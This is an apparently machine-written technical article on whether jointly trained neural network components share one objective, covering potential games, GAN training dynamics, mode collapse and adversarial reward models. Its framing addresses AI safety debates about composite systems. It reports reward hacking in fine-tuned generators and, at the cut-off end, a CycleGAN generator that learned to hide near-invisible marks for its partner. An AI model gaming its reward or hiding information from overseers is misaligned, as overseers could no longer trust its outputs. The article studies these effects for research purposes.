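# Jointly trained AI components with opposed or distinct objectives

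## What it means for jointly trained components to have one objective

Many machine learning systems consist of parts that learn at the same time, each with its own objective. In a generative adversarial network, one neural network produces images while a second learns to tell them from photographs. In much of reinforcement learning, one part chooses actions and another estimates how well they will turn out. Other designs pair a manager with a worker, or have two language models argue before a judge. Each part is a component, and together they form a composite. Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, listed seven families of models built this way and treated the training of each as a game among its modules. It is not obvious whether such a composite, or the process that trains it, pursues one objective.

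The question matters in AI safety because of a dispute about what advanced AI will look like. Earlier writing often pictured a single agent that chooses every action to maximize one utility function. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed instead that very capable AI could take the form of many services, each performing a bounded task such as translating a text or developing new services. Drexler argued that such a collection need not become a single maximizer, because there is no canonical way to add up the utilities of different agents, services can compete with or criticize one another, and a fixed function cannot adapt its behaviour to suit another agent's purpose. Joint training removes the last of these reasons, because the services are no longer fixed with respect to one another. For example, a language model might supply a translator and a text classifier, which both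 send their errors back to improve it. Readers soon asked whether services trained together would fuse into one agent. Drexler had called for further study of when coupled services develop unintended agent-like behaviour.

### Losses, rewards and joint training

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing, such as the average error of its predictions. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, replacing w with w − η∇L(w), where w stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If the steps are small enough, the loss falls until the slopes reach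 zero. With one loss and one set of parameters, training has a clear objective, which is to reduce that loss.

In reinforcement learning, the system acts in an environment and receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. In *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning*, Zhang, Imani and colleagues (2026) write the return of learner i as the expected value of Σ γᵗ·rᵢ, where rᵢ is its reward at time t and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. This expectation depends on every learner's policy. Raising a return is the same as lowering its negative, so the mathematics of losses also applies to rewards.

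In joint training, all components learn at the same time. Each component updates only its own parameters, using only its own loss, but that loss also depends on the current state of the other components. An update to one component therefore changes the gradients of the others' losses. A small gradient step is no longer guaranteed to lower a component's loss, because another component's update may raise it.

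### The simultaneous gradient and the test for a common objective

Two components with one parameter each are enough to show the main possibilities. Let the first control x and the second control y, with losses

L₁ = x²/2 + a·xy

L₂ = y²/2 + b·xy

The squared terms pull each parameter toward zero. The product terms couple the components. The coefficient a sets how much the first component's slope depends on y, and b sets how much the second component's slope depends on x.

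The simultaneous gradient consists of the slope of each loss with respect to the parameters its component controls. Here it is (x + a·y, y + b·x), and joint training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The gradient omits the slope of L₁ with respect to y, although y affects L₁, because the first component does not control y.

A potential function is a single function φ whose gradient equals the simultaneous gradient. If one exists, joint training is gradient descent on φ, and someone who saw only the parameter updates could not tell the composite from one network trained on φ. Game theorists have studied games with this property since Monderer and Shapley introduced them in 1996. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that there is no reason to expect a potential function to exist in general, and *MultiLRSGA* (2026) likewise starts from the premise that no single scalar function governs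 learning problems with several interacting objectives.

The test uses the matrix of second derivatives, which contains the derivative of each entry of the simultaneous gradient with respect to each parameter. Some papers call it the Hessian of the game and others the Jacobian. In the example, its rows are (1, a) and (b, 1). A potential exists exactly when this matrix is symmetric at every point, which here means a = b.

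One half of the test is that if φ exists, the matrix must be symmetric, because its entries are the second derivatives of φ, which do not depend on the order of differentiation. For the other half, we can try to build φ by adding up the simultaneous gradient along a path from the origin to the point (x, y). Going along x and then y gives x²/2 + y²/2 + b·xy, while the reverse order gives x²/2 + y²/2 + a·xy. These totals differ by (a − b)·xy, so φ can have a single value at every point only if a = b.

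Zhang and colleagues state that this second half requires the region of allowed parameters to be open and simply connected, which means roughly that it has no holes a path could loop around. *On Characterizations of Potential and Ordinal Potential Games* (2024) gives a version for convex sets. Neural network parameters can normally take any real value, so the obstacle is usually the symmetry requirement, not the shape of the region.

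### Descent and rotation

Any square matrix splits uniquely into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, whose entries change sign when rows and columns swap. Balduzzi and colleagues split the matrix of second derivatives this way. In the example, the symmetric part has rows (1, (a+b)/2) and ((a+b)/2, 1), and the antisymmetric part has rows (0, (a−b)/2) and (−(a−b)/2, 0). The game has a potential if the antisymmetric part is zero everywhere. If the symmetric part is zero everywhere, they call the game Hamiltonian, after the equations of classical mechanics, and show that training then conserves a quantity, much as a frictionless orbit conserves energy.

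When joint training takes very small steps, half the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate −(x² + y² + (a+b)·xy). This rate depends on a + b, which comes from the symmetric part, but not on a − b, which comes from the antisymmetric part. *A Low-Rank Symplectic Gradient Adjustment Method for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2025) makes the same point for games in general: near an equilibrium, the symmetric part determines how fast the motion loses energy, and the antisymmetric part contributes only rotation.

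The two-parameter example is still useful for a real composite with millions of parameters, because an antisymmetric matrix of any size breaks up, in suitable coordinates, into separate rotations in two-dimensional planes. *From Scalar Games to Unconstrained Network Zero-Sum Games* (2026) uses this classical result to extend findings from two-parameter games to large networks of players. The symmetric part usually doesn't simplify in the same coordinates, so the two-parameter picture is exact for pure rotation but only a guide when both parts are present.

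### Four settings of the example

When a = b, the potential is φ = x²/2 + y²/2 + a·xy. The two losses differ, since L₁ has no y² term and L₂ has no x² term, but the difference has no effect because neither component can change a term that contains only the other's parameter. Identical losses are therefore sufficient for a common objective but not necessary.

Now let a and b differ but share a sign, say a = 0.8 and b = 0.2. The matrix is no longer symmetric, so no exact potential exists. *Generalized potential games* (Duong, Dang-Ha and colleagues, 2019) sets out a broader definition that allows each component's gradient to carry its own positive weight. The condition becomes α₁·a = α₂·b, which α₁ = 0.2 and α₂ = 0.8 satisfy. The common function is then φ = 0.1x² + 0.4y² + 0.16xy. Multiplying the first component's learning rate by 0.2 and the second's by 0.8 turns joint training into gradient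 descent on φ. Even at equal learning rates, each parameter moves downhill on φ, though not along the steepest path. It seems fair to count this as one objective.

When b = 0, the second component minimizes y²/2 regardless of the first, while the first is trained toward a target, −a·y, that moves as y shrinks. No weighting gives the two components a single objective, since α₁·a = α₂·0 would require a weight of zero for the first component, which would switch off its training. Joint training still settles at the origin without cycling, though not always directly. With a = 3, a run that starts at x = −1 and y = 1 moves away from the origin before returning.

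In the remaining case, a = −b, whatever the product term adds to one loss it subtracts from the other, and no positive weights can make a and b agree in sign. The parameters spiral into the origin, rotating faster as a grows. At a = 1 the spiral is hardly visible, because the distance from the origin shrinks by a factor of more than 500 during one full turn. At a = 10 a full turn removes only about half of the distance. Without the squared terms, nothing would pull the parameters inward. The losses would be xy and −xy, the standard example in *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019), and the parameters would circle the origin forever.

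Those descriptions assume infinitely small steps, but real training steps are finite. With a = −b = 10, joint training converges only if the learning rate is below about 0.02, whereas without the coupling any rate below 2 would work. In the pure xy and −xy game, every finite step increases the distance from the origin, so simultaneous gradient descent spirals outward at any learning rate. Letcher and colleagues list slow convergence of this kind among the practical drawbacks of rotation. Another drawback is that, without a single objective, developers have no single number for judging whether training is making progress.

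When a = −b, the two components train on a single function, x²/2 − y²/2 + a·xy, which the first descends and the second climbs. Adversarial training generally has this form, and the shared formula does not mean that the components share an objective.

### What the test does not settle

An observer who sees a composite converge learns little about whether its components share an objective. When a = −b, joint training converges even though there is no potential. When a = b = 2, there is a potential, but it equals −x² along the line y = −x, so it has no minimum and joint training diverges along that line.

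Whether two components have one objective depends on how each component's slope responds to the other's parameters, not on whether their losses are opposed. Two components are zero-sum when one's gain is exactly the other's loss. Balduzzi and colleagues give the pair x² + y² and −(x² + y²), which is zero-sum but has the potential x² − y², because the slope each component follows does not depend on the other's parameter. In the example with a = −b, the losses add up to x²/2 + y²/2, so the game is not zero-sum, yet it still rotates. Zero-sum is also a weak description of games with many players, since any game becomes zero-sum if one adds a dummy player whose loss is minus the sum of the others.

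For large networks, a measure of degree is also more useful than an exact yes or no. Zhang and colleagues find the potential whose gradient comes closest to the actual joint update over a sample of parameter settings, and treat the remainder, expressed as a share between 0 and 1, as the part that no single objective explains. In the two-parameter example, with settings spread evenly in all directions around the origin, this share is (a − b)²/(4 + 2a² + 2b²). It equals one sixth for a = 1 and b = 0, one half for a = 1 and b = −1, and nine tenths for a = 3 and b = −3. For a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the share is about 0.07, but it is zero if the measure weights the two parameters as the rescaling requires. The result therefore depends on the weights and on the region sampled, so a value measured over one stretch of training may not hold elsewhere.

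Whether joint training follows one function can depend on the training rule as well as the component losses. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a correction, symplectic gradient adjustment, that uses the antisymmetric part of the matrix to change the update. In the example with a = −b, a correction of strength 1 cancels the rotation. The adjusted update becomes (1 + a²)·(x, y), so descent moves straight toward the origin. This update has a potential, although the original did not. Zhang and colleagues go further and discard the leftover part of the update. In their experiments, including some on the multi-agent test suite Melting Pot, this made training more stable and raised final returns.

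### Equilibrium, leaders and blocked signals

An equilibrium is a state in which no component can improve its own loss by changing only its own parameters. For neural networks, researchers usually use a local version, in which no small change helps. The origin is an equilibrium of the example for every choice of a and b, including a = b = 2, where both components would gain if x and y moved apart at the same time but neither gains by moving alone. Letcher and colleagues make the same observation about two components that share the loss xy. Their equilibrium is a saddle of the shared loss, so even components with identical losses can be at an equilibrium far from the best they could do together.

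So far both components have moved at the same pace. In a leader and follower arrangement, the follower adapts quickly to the leader, and training optimizes the leader against the follower's response. If the second component follows, it sets y = −b·x almost at once. Substituting this into L₁ gives (1/2 − ab)·x², a function of x alone, and the leader does gradient descent on that function. The leader's training therefore has a single objective whatever the signs of a and b, but that objective is the leader's own loss with the follower's response substituted in.

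This can change whether training converges. When a = b = 0.8, the composite has a potential under simultaneous training and converges to its minimum at the origin. If the second component is instead a follower, the leader's loss becomes −0.14x². The leader learns to exploit the follower's response, and can lower its loss without limit by making x ever larger.

A stop-gradient blocks the training signal along a chosen path, so that no component learns to exploit that path. If a stop-gradient removes y's response to x from the leader's training signal, the leader treats y as fixed. Its slope in the case above is then 0.36x instead of −0.28x, and it returns to the origin. A stop-gradient can also remove a common objective. Suppose both components train on the shared loss x²/2 + y²/2 + a·xy, and a stop-gradient blocks the product term's signal to y. The second component then trains only on y²/2,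 which is the one-way case b = 0, and the potential no longer exists. Engineers use stop-gradients for many reasons, including stability, and may remove a common objective unintentionally.

### Two senses of "single optimizer"

The phrase "single optimizer" can describe the training or the trained system. A composite is a single optimizer in training if its joint update descends one function. The potential test, with rescaling allowed, determines whether it does. A composite is a single optimizer in behaviour if, once finished, it acts as one agent pursuing one goal would, however it was trained. Judging this requires a definition of an agent, and the causal definitions researchers have proposed depend on whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects.

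The first sense does not imply the second. In Drexler's example, training may heavily optimize a machine translation network, yet the network still has no goal beyond translating the current sentence. Drexler also distinguishes the reinforcement learning algorithm, which uses rewards but performs no actions, from the policy it produces, which acts but need not seek reward. This distinction is less clear for a policy that keeps learning during use or plans toward distant outcomes.

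The lack of a potential in training also does not rule out unified behaviour. When the spiral with a = −b reaches the origin and training stops, only a pair of numbers remains, and one cannot tell from them that the components opposed each other. Whether a large composite trained this way acts like one agent depends on what its final parameters compute. Drexler accepts that combined services could implement anything up to a unitary agent, and notes that evolution produced powerful agents from lesser cognitive systems.

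In outer selection, developers choose among whole trained systems, or among their settings, by one overall score, much as evolution selects among whole organisms. Drexler describes reinforcement learning algorithms as competing for the approval of developers, who retain some, modify others and discard the rest. Such selection is a further source of unity, and it operates even where the joint update has no potential. For instance, a developer could train the two-parameter example under many values of a, b and the learning rate, and keep the run that reached the origin soonest. Each run with a = −b would still rotate, but the developer would have used a single criterion to choose which run to keep. Outer selection is coarser than gradient descent, which adjusts every parameter at every step. Picking the best of 1,000 runs supplies only about ten bits of information, though repeated rounds add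 up.

*Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) combines separate rewards with selection of this kind. It applies to systems assembled from language models, search tools and other parts, where gradient descent through the whole system is impossible and the adjustable settings include prompts and choices of model. Each component gets its own learned reward, trained to rank the component's outputs by how well the whole system would do with them. These rewards become less accurate as the other components change, so the method keeps updating them. It improves one component at a time and accepts a change only if the whole system's score rises on a small validation set. Across five systems, the average relative improvement over strong baselines was 11.92 percent. Under certain conditions, the method provably converges to an equilibrium, where no change to a single component would raise the overall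 score. So although one score decides every change, the system may still stop at a point where two components would have to change together to do better.

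## Generator and discriminator: generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has two parts: a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which estimates the probability that an image came from the training data rather than the generator. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced GANs in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). They distinguished GAN training from ordinary optimization because its goal is a saddle point, where one function is at a minimum in the generator's parameters and at a maximum in the discriminator's. But they also proved that, against a perfect discriminator, the generator minimizes a single well-defined quantity. Researchers disagree about how much of GAN training in practice this theorem explains.

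### The loss and the training loop

Write D(x) for the discriminator's estimate that image x is real, and G(z) for the image that the generator makes from random input z. The game has one value function:

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over training images and the second is over random inputs. Training adjusts the discriminator's parameters to increase V and the generator's parameters to decrease it. If the discriminator rates every real image 0.9 and every generated image 0.1, V is 2 log 0.9, about −0.21. If it cannot tell them apart and rates every image 0.5, V is 2 log 0.5, about −1.39.

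One round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of random inputs, run the generator on them, and draw an equal number of training images.
2. Compute V on this batch and move the discriminator's parameters a small step up the gradient.
3. Repeat these two steps until the discriminator has had k updates. Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1.
4. Draw fresh random inputs and move the generator's parameters a small step down the gradient of the second term, holding the discriminator fixed.

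The generator's gradient passes back through the discriminator. Training images do not enter the generator's update directly, so the generator learns about the data only through this gradient.

### What the generator minimizes against a perfect discriminator

Hold the generator fixed, and let p(x) be the probability density of image x in the data and q(x) its density among generated images. Image x then contributes p·log D + q·log(1 − D) to V. A discriminator with unlimited capacity can choose D separately for every image, so we can set the derivative p/D − q/(1 − D) to zero. This gives the optimal discriminator:

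D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Substituting D* into V leaves a function of the generator alone. Let m = (p + q)/2 be the average of the two distributions. Replacing p + q by 2m takes log 2 out of each term, which leaves

C(G) = −log 4 + KL(p‖m) + KL(q‖m) = −log 4 + 2·JSD(p, q)

KL(p‖m) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/m) over images drawn from p. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, half the sum of the two KL terms. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and log 2, about 0.69, when they do not overlap. C(G) therefore has its minimum, −log 4, exactly when the generator reproduces the data distribution.

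For example, suppose only two images exist, A and B. They are equally common in the data, but the generator produces A 90 percent of the time. The optimal discriminator rates A at 0.36 and B at 0.83, and C is about −1.18, which is 0.20 above its minimum. Producing B more often lowers C until the split is even and the optimal discriminator rates both at 0.5.

This is a leader and follower arrangement with the generator as leader, and C(G) is the leader's single objective.

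### Where practice departs from the theorem

The theorem assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum before every generator step. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected this in practice because it would take too much computation and overfit a finite dataset. With k = 1, the discriminator stays near its optimum only if the generator changes slowly. Their convergence proof also assumes that training can adjust the generated distribution q freely, whereas real training adjusts network parameters. They concluded that "the proofs do not apply" to the networks they trained. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that the results depend on convexity. V is convex in q, but there is no reason to expect it to be convex in a neural network's parameters.

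Goodfellow and colleagues also changed the generator's loss. Early in training, the discriminator rejects generated images with high confidence, and log(1 − D) becomes almost flat. If the discriminator converts a raw score s to the probability D with a sigmoid function, the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to s has size D, which is only 0.01 for an image rated 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore recommended that the generator minimize −log D instead, which has a slope of size 1 − D, or 0.99 for the same image. Researchers call this the non-saturating loss and the original the minimax loss.

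The non-saturating game is no longer zero-sum, because the sum of the two losses varies. On a generated image rated 0.5, each component's loss is 0.69, for a total of 1.39. On one rated 0.01, the discriminator's loss is 0.01 and the generator's is 4.61, for a total of 4.62. The components' objectives are still opposed, since raising the rating of a generated image lowers the generator's loss and raises the discriminator's. In both versions of the game, this opposition means that the cross terms of the matrix in the potential test have opposite signs near equilibrium, so the joint update has no potential.

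### The smallest possible GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced the game to two parameters. In their Dirac-GAN, every data point is the number 0 and the generator always outputs one number, θ. The discriminator gives a number x the score ψ·x, and a higher score marks x as fake. In the simplest, linear case, the generator's loss is ψθ and the discriminator's is −ψθ, so this is the game with losses xy and −xy from the previous section. The equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0, where the generator matches the data and the discriminator gives every number the same score.

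With learning rate h, a simultaneous step is

θ → θ − hψ

ψ → ψ + hθ

If training starts at θ = 1 and ψ = 0 with h = 0.1, the first step leaves θ at 1 and raises ψ to 0.1. The second gives θ = 0.99 and ψ = 0.2. Each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + h²) = √1.01, or about 1.005. After 100 steps the distance is about 1.64, and the parameters have circled the equilibrium about one and a half times. *Global Convergence to the Equilibrium of GANs using Variational Inequalities* (2018) derives the same factor for a two-parameter subsystem of another GAN and shows that no schedule of step sizes avoids the divergence.

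The parameters overshoot because the discriminator's slope, ψ, keeps growing while the generator is away from the data. After 16 steps θ is about −0.03, so the generator is almost exactly right, but ψ has reached about 1.08, close to its largest value on that first turn. The slope therefore pushes the generator past the data, and the generator can't return until the slope reverses.

In this example, updating the components in turn, as the 2014 algorithm does, stops the parameters from drifting outward, but they still circle. With tiny steps the path is again a circle. Because the parameters return to their starting point, no function of them can fall at every moment of training, which is a stronger result than ruling out a potential. With the non-saturating loss, training does converge in the limit of tiny steps, although Mescheder and colleagues describe the rate as extremely slow.

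In the leader and follower version, the discriminator is fully trained before every generator step. If ψ is restricted to lie between −1 and 1, the discriminator sets it to 1 when θ is positive and to −1 when θ is negative. The generator then descends a single, sensible objective, |θ|, which is its distance from the data. This is a small example of the Wasserstein GAN, a variant that limits the discriminator's slope so that the generator's objective is a distance between distributions. But the best ψ jumps between −1 and 1 as θ crosses zero, and a discriminator that gets a fixed number of small updates per generator step can't change ψ that quickly. Mescheder and colleagues proved that the Wasserstein GAN also generally fails to converge when the discriminator is trained this way.

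This small example is relevant to networks that generate photographs. Earlier work had shown that GAN training converges near the equilibrium when the data fill the space around them. Photographs don't meet this condition. Almost every arrangement of pixels is noise, so realistic images occupy only a thin surface within the space of all images. Nothing in the loss forces the discriminator to be flat in directions that lead off this surface, just as nothing forces ψ to zero in the Dirac-GAN.

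### How a gradient penalty changes the spiral

The remedy is a gradient penalty, which adds a term to the discriminator's loss proportional to the squared slope of its output with respect to the input image. In the Dirac-GAN this term is γψ²/2, where γ sets its strength, and the discriminator's update becomes ψ → ψ + h(θ − γψ).

As long as γ is below 2, each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 − hγ + h², averaged over a full rotation. The h² term is the same outward push as before, and the penalty outweighs it only if γ > h. The table shows the result from the same starting point with h = 0.1. Its last column gives the share of the joint update that no single objective explains, as defined in the previous section.

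| Penalty strength γ | Distance after 100 steps | Share with no single objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.64 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.33 |

At γ = 2 the circling disappears entirely, and Mescheder and colleagues compare the behaviour there to a normal optimization problem. Only the path is similar, because the two components still have opposed incentives. The penalty pulls the discriminator towards zero regardless of the generator, but it leaves the coupling between them unchanged, with cross terms of 1 and −1. Near the equilibrium, one can always construct a function that decreases along the converging paths, but no single function has slopes that both components follow.

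For GANs in general, Mescheder and colleagues proved that penalizing the discriminator's slope at either real images (R1) or generated images (R2) makes training converge. The proof assumes that the generator can reproduce the data and that training starts close enough to the equilibrium. In their image experiments, training without a penalty soon produced images with very little variety, while R1 allowed stable training on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on faces at a resolution of 1024 × 1024.

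### Does one divergence guide the learning?

Many later GANs replaced the Jensen-Shannon divergence with another measure of distance between distributions, on the theory that the choice of measure determines how well the generator learns. Fedus, Rosca and colleagues disagreed in *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017), writing that GANs "do not minimize a single training criterion" and that a divergence can describe where training ends without describing how it gets there.

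In their main experiment, Fedus and colleagues tested a thought experiment that others had used against GANs. The data lie on a line in a space of many dimensions, and the generator starts out producing points on a parallel line. Because the lines do not overlap, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them stays at log 2 however close they are, so gradient descent on it could not bring them together. A GAN with the non-saturating loss still moved its line onto the data. It fitted the data less well as the number of dimensions grew, but a single success refutes the claim that the task is impossible. Fedus and colleagues also varied the number of discriminator updates per generator update. With 100 updates, training is closer to the theorem's assumption of a perfect discriminator, but the non-saturating GAN fitted the data worse than it did with 1, 5 or 10.

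Another test used a gradient penalty that researchers had designed to make the Wasserstein GAN's distance estimate valid. On the divergence view, this penalty should have no special value in other GANs. Fedus and colleagues added it to the non-saturating GAN and trained on coloured digits, faces and small photographs. It improved the best results and made training much less sensitive to the settings. The faces and photographs were similar in quality to the Wasserstein version's, although the non-saturating GAN used one discriminator update per step and the Wasserstein version used five. This suggests that the penalty helps mostly by stabilising training, as it does in the Dirac-GAN.

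This case has a gap, because the parallel-lines experiment pairs the non-saturating loss with a divergence that belongs to the minimax loss. *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (2020) shows that non-saturating training approximately minimizes a different divergence, an f-divergence, and treats the discriminator as an auxiliary means of estimating it. This answers the complaint that the most widely used GAN loss had no corresponding divergence. It does not obviously explain the parallel lines, since f-divergences compare densities point by point and also do not measure how far apart two non-overlapping distributions are.

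Schäfer, Zheng and Anandkumar (2019) generalized this weakness into a dilemma in *Implicit competitive regularization in GANs*. An unrestricted discriminator can memorize the finite set of training images and separate them perfectly from anything the generator makes, so the divergence is at its maximum for good and bad generators alike. Limiting the discriminator's slope requires a measure of how similar two images are, and the usual choice, pixel-by-pixel distance, matches human vision poorly. The paper also cites a large 2017 comparison that found no systematic differences between GANs built on different divergences.

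One explanation for why GANs work is that both components learn at once. In a simple example, x descends the function x² + 10xy + y² while y climbs it. If x is held at zero, y climbs away from the origin forever, so the origin is the worst point for y and not an equilibrium. But when both move, with learning rates of 0.09 for x and 0.01 for y, they converge to the origin. When y moves away, x responds by making the 10xy term negative, which lowers the value y is trying to raise. With both rates at 0.03 the pair diverges, so convergence depends on y, which represents the discriminator, learning more slowly than x.

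To look for the same effect in a real GAN, they trained one on handwritten digits until its images were good, then froze the generator and kept training the discriminator. The discriminator's loss quickly fell almost to zero, whereas it stayed roughly stable when both components continued to train from the same point. After the discriminator had trained alone, a few generator updates were enough to raise its loss sharply. So this GAN was making good images at a point where the discriminator could easily have improved by training alone. This is evidence against the divergence view, and also against the view of Fedus and colleagues, who still describe training as an approach to equilibrium.

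It is less certain why simultaneous training should favour good images. Schäfer and colleagues suppose that discriminators are quicker to detect flaws that people also notice, so generators without those flaws face a slower opponent and are more stable. They found some support for this in experiments on small photographs, where new discriminators took longer to learn to reject images from better generators. They then trained a GAN with competitive gradient descent, in which each component's update anticipates the other's. Without any penalty, it achieved the highest image-quality score of the combinations they tried, although each step took more computation. This fits their explanation, but the method could have helped simply because it damps rotation and so makes training stable.

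I think the two sides are partly describing different regimes. The closer a GAN comes to having a slow generator and a fully trained discriminator, the better a divergence describes it. In practice, GANs run far from that limit, and the evidence that a single objective guides them there is weak.

### Mode collapse

A GAN's most familiar failure is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few of the kinds of image in the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that this happens when the generator trains too much between updates to the discriminator.

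In the two-image example, suppose the discriminator rates A at 0.6 and B at 0.5. If the discriminator stays fixed, the generator's best response is to produce A every time, because it gets no reward for variety. The discriminator then learns that A is usually fake, and its optimal ratings become one third for A and 1 for B. The generator's best response is now to produce only B. This cycle can continue indefinitely, with the generator never covering both images.

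Mode collapse does not minimize the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is about 0.22 for a generator that makes only A and zero for one that makes both equally often. A generator that descended the divergence would therefore leave the collapsed state. The theorem assumes that the generator leads and the discriminator follows. Collapse comes from reversing these roles, which happens when the generator adapts faster than the discriminator.

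In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) emphasize a different cause, the form of the loss. The usual loss scores real and generated images separately, so a single boundary can be enough to separate them. The generator can then reduce its loss by moving all its images just across the nearest part of that boundary. Huang and colleagues adopted the existing relativistic loss, which scores each generated image relative to a real one. In effect, this keeps a boundary around every real image, and earlier theoretical work had shown that the loss surface has no local minima at collapsed solutions.

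A better loss surface doesn't guarantee that joint training will find the solution, and Huang and colleagues proved that the relativistic loss without a penalty sometimes fails to converge. They tested the two remedies on a dataset of stacked digits with 1,000 distinct combinations. With R1 alone, training diverged under both the usual and the relativistic loss. With R1 and R2 together, both converged, but the usual loss recovered only 693 of the combinations, while the relativistic loss recovered all 1,000. Adding R2 therefore stabilized training, and changing the loss improved variety. The failure of R1 alone also shows the limits of a local convergence theorem, which applies only near the equilibrium, because early training is far from it.

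Huang and colleagues built this loss into a simplified modern network called R3GAN. On a standard set of face photographs at 256 × 256, it reached a Fréchet inception distance of 2.75, against 3.78 for the established StyleGAN2. This score, which developers commonly use to choose among whole GANs, compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. On ImageNet at 64 × 64, R3GAN scored 2.09, slightly better than the 2.23 of a leading diffusion model that needs 79 passes through its network per image instead of one. R3GAN's images were about as varied as those of diffusion models, or slightly less so. Most of the improvement over the stripped-down starting point came from the new architecture. The loss alone lowered the distance on faces from 12.46 to 11.65, and the architecture then lowered it to 7.05 before final tuning. They did not test R3GAN on large text-to-image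 tasks.

Schäfer and colleagues attributed the limited success of gradient penalties to their reliance on pixel distance. R3GAN's R1 and R2 penalties rely on the same distance, yet they work very well. Their success does not support the divergence view either, because Huang and colleagues justify the penalties by their effect on convergence.

### Discriminators as a moving reward

Adversarial training became less popular as large language models rose, but it is now also used in reinforcement learning. Developers often fine-tune a generative model by rewarding outputs that another model scores highly. The tuned model may then learn to produce outputs that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. A discriminator can make this harder because it keeps learning to recognize the model's current outputs.

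*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) applies the idea to a model that plays chords along with a live melody. Rewarding harmony alone had taught earlier models to repeat a few safe chords. The new method adds three terms with equal weight: a reward for how well the chords fit the melody, penalties for breaking musical rules, and a realism reward of −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a chord sequence came from the human-composed data. The discriminator receives only the chords, so it judges whether a progression is natural, not whether it suits the melody. Gradients cannot pass through the sampling of chords, so the chord model receives only the final score.

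A discriminator that learns too fast would leave the chord model with no useful signal. Wu and colleagues therefore updated the discriminator once for every five updates of the chord model during the first 200 steps. After that, they updated it only when the average realism reward over the last three steps exceeded 1.0, which corresponds to rating the model's chords about 63 percent likely to be real. Over 1,000 updates of the chord model, they updated the discriminator only 67 times.

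The table compares the full method with a version that lacks only the realism reward. Harmony is the share of time the melody note belongs to the current chord, and diversity estimates the effective number of distinct chord patterns.

| Setting | Harmony, with and without | Diversity, with and without |
|---|---|---|
| Test melodies | 0.497 and 0.476 | 26.6 and 20.8 |
| Melodies from an unseen dataset | 0.470 and 0.447 | 11.3 and 8.0 |
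| A second model that adapts as it plays | 0.648 and 0.540 | 12.9 and 5.7 |

Human-composed chords for the test melodies have a diversity of 27.9, so the discriminator restored most of the diversity that reward hacking had removed. The gain held across three random seeds and with a different reinforcement learning algorithm. Twelve experienced musicians also rated the full method above an earlier system for speed of adaptation and their sense of control. That comparison is less controlled, because the earlier system differed in its training data and in other ways.

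The discriminator did not prevent every kind of reward hacking. When Wu and colleagues removed the rule penalties, the chord model learned to produce invalidly formatted sequences. When they doubled the weight on realism, the harmony score on the test melodies fell to 0.456, because the model raised the discriminator's score at the expense of fitting the melody.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, used the reward model itself as the discriminator. They fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, and whenever its average reward exceeded that of a set of reference images, they took this as a sign of reward hacking and retrained the reward model to prefer the references. In another version, the reward came from a small trainable layer on top of a fixed vision network, and human judges preferred the resulting images to the original model's for aesthetics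 72.4 percent of the time. The reference images, which served as the "real" data, came from Qwen-Image, another image generator that the developers considered better.

Related designs differ mainly in what the discriminator distinguishes. In *RAPID^3* (2025), it separates images made with computational shortcuts from images made without them, and its output supplements an ordinary image reward. *SHIFT* (2026) fine-tunes a video generator and also updates the reward model adversarially.

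These systems come closer to having one objective than a classic GAN does, because their discriminators change so rarely. After the first 200 steps, the chord model's discriminator stayed frozen for about 97 percent of the updates, and during each frozen stretch the chord model maximized a fixed reward. Its training was therefore a series of ordinary optimization problems, adversarial only in that the discriminator occasionally changed the reward.

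### What remains after training

Developers normally discard the discriminator when training ends. Producing an image takes only a pass through the generator, and the musicians played with the chord model alone. In the ideal case the discriminator would be of no further use, since at equilibrium it outputs 0.5 for every input.

Once trained, the image generator is a fixed function from random numbers to pictures, and it no longer has an opponent. The chord model is somewhat closer to an agent, because it chooses each chord based on what has been played and it learned from rewards for whole performances. But it received those rewards as a single sum, and it no longer has an opponent either.

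## Two image translators that hid information for each other: CycleGAN

CycleGAN converts images from one style to another, for example aerial photographs into street maps. Its two generators each compete against their own discriminator, but they also cooperate with each other through a shared loss term. Although this was not planned, the generator that made maps learned to add nearly invisible marks to them, and the other generator learned to use those marks to rebuild the original photographs.

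### Four networks and three loss terms

*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN for cases where no one has matched examples such as a photograph and a map of the same place. Translator G turns a photograph x into a map G(x), and translator F turns a map y into a photograph F(y). Discriminator D_Y learns to tell real maps from G's maps, and discriminator D_X learns to tell real photographs from F's.

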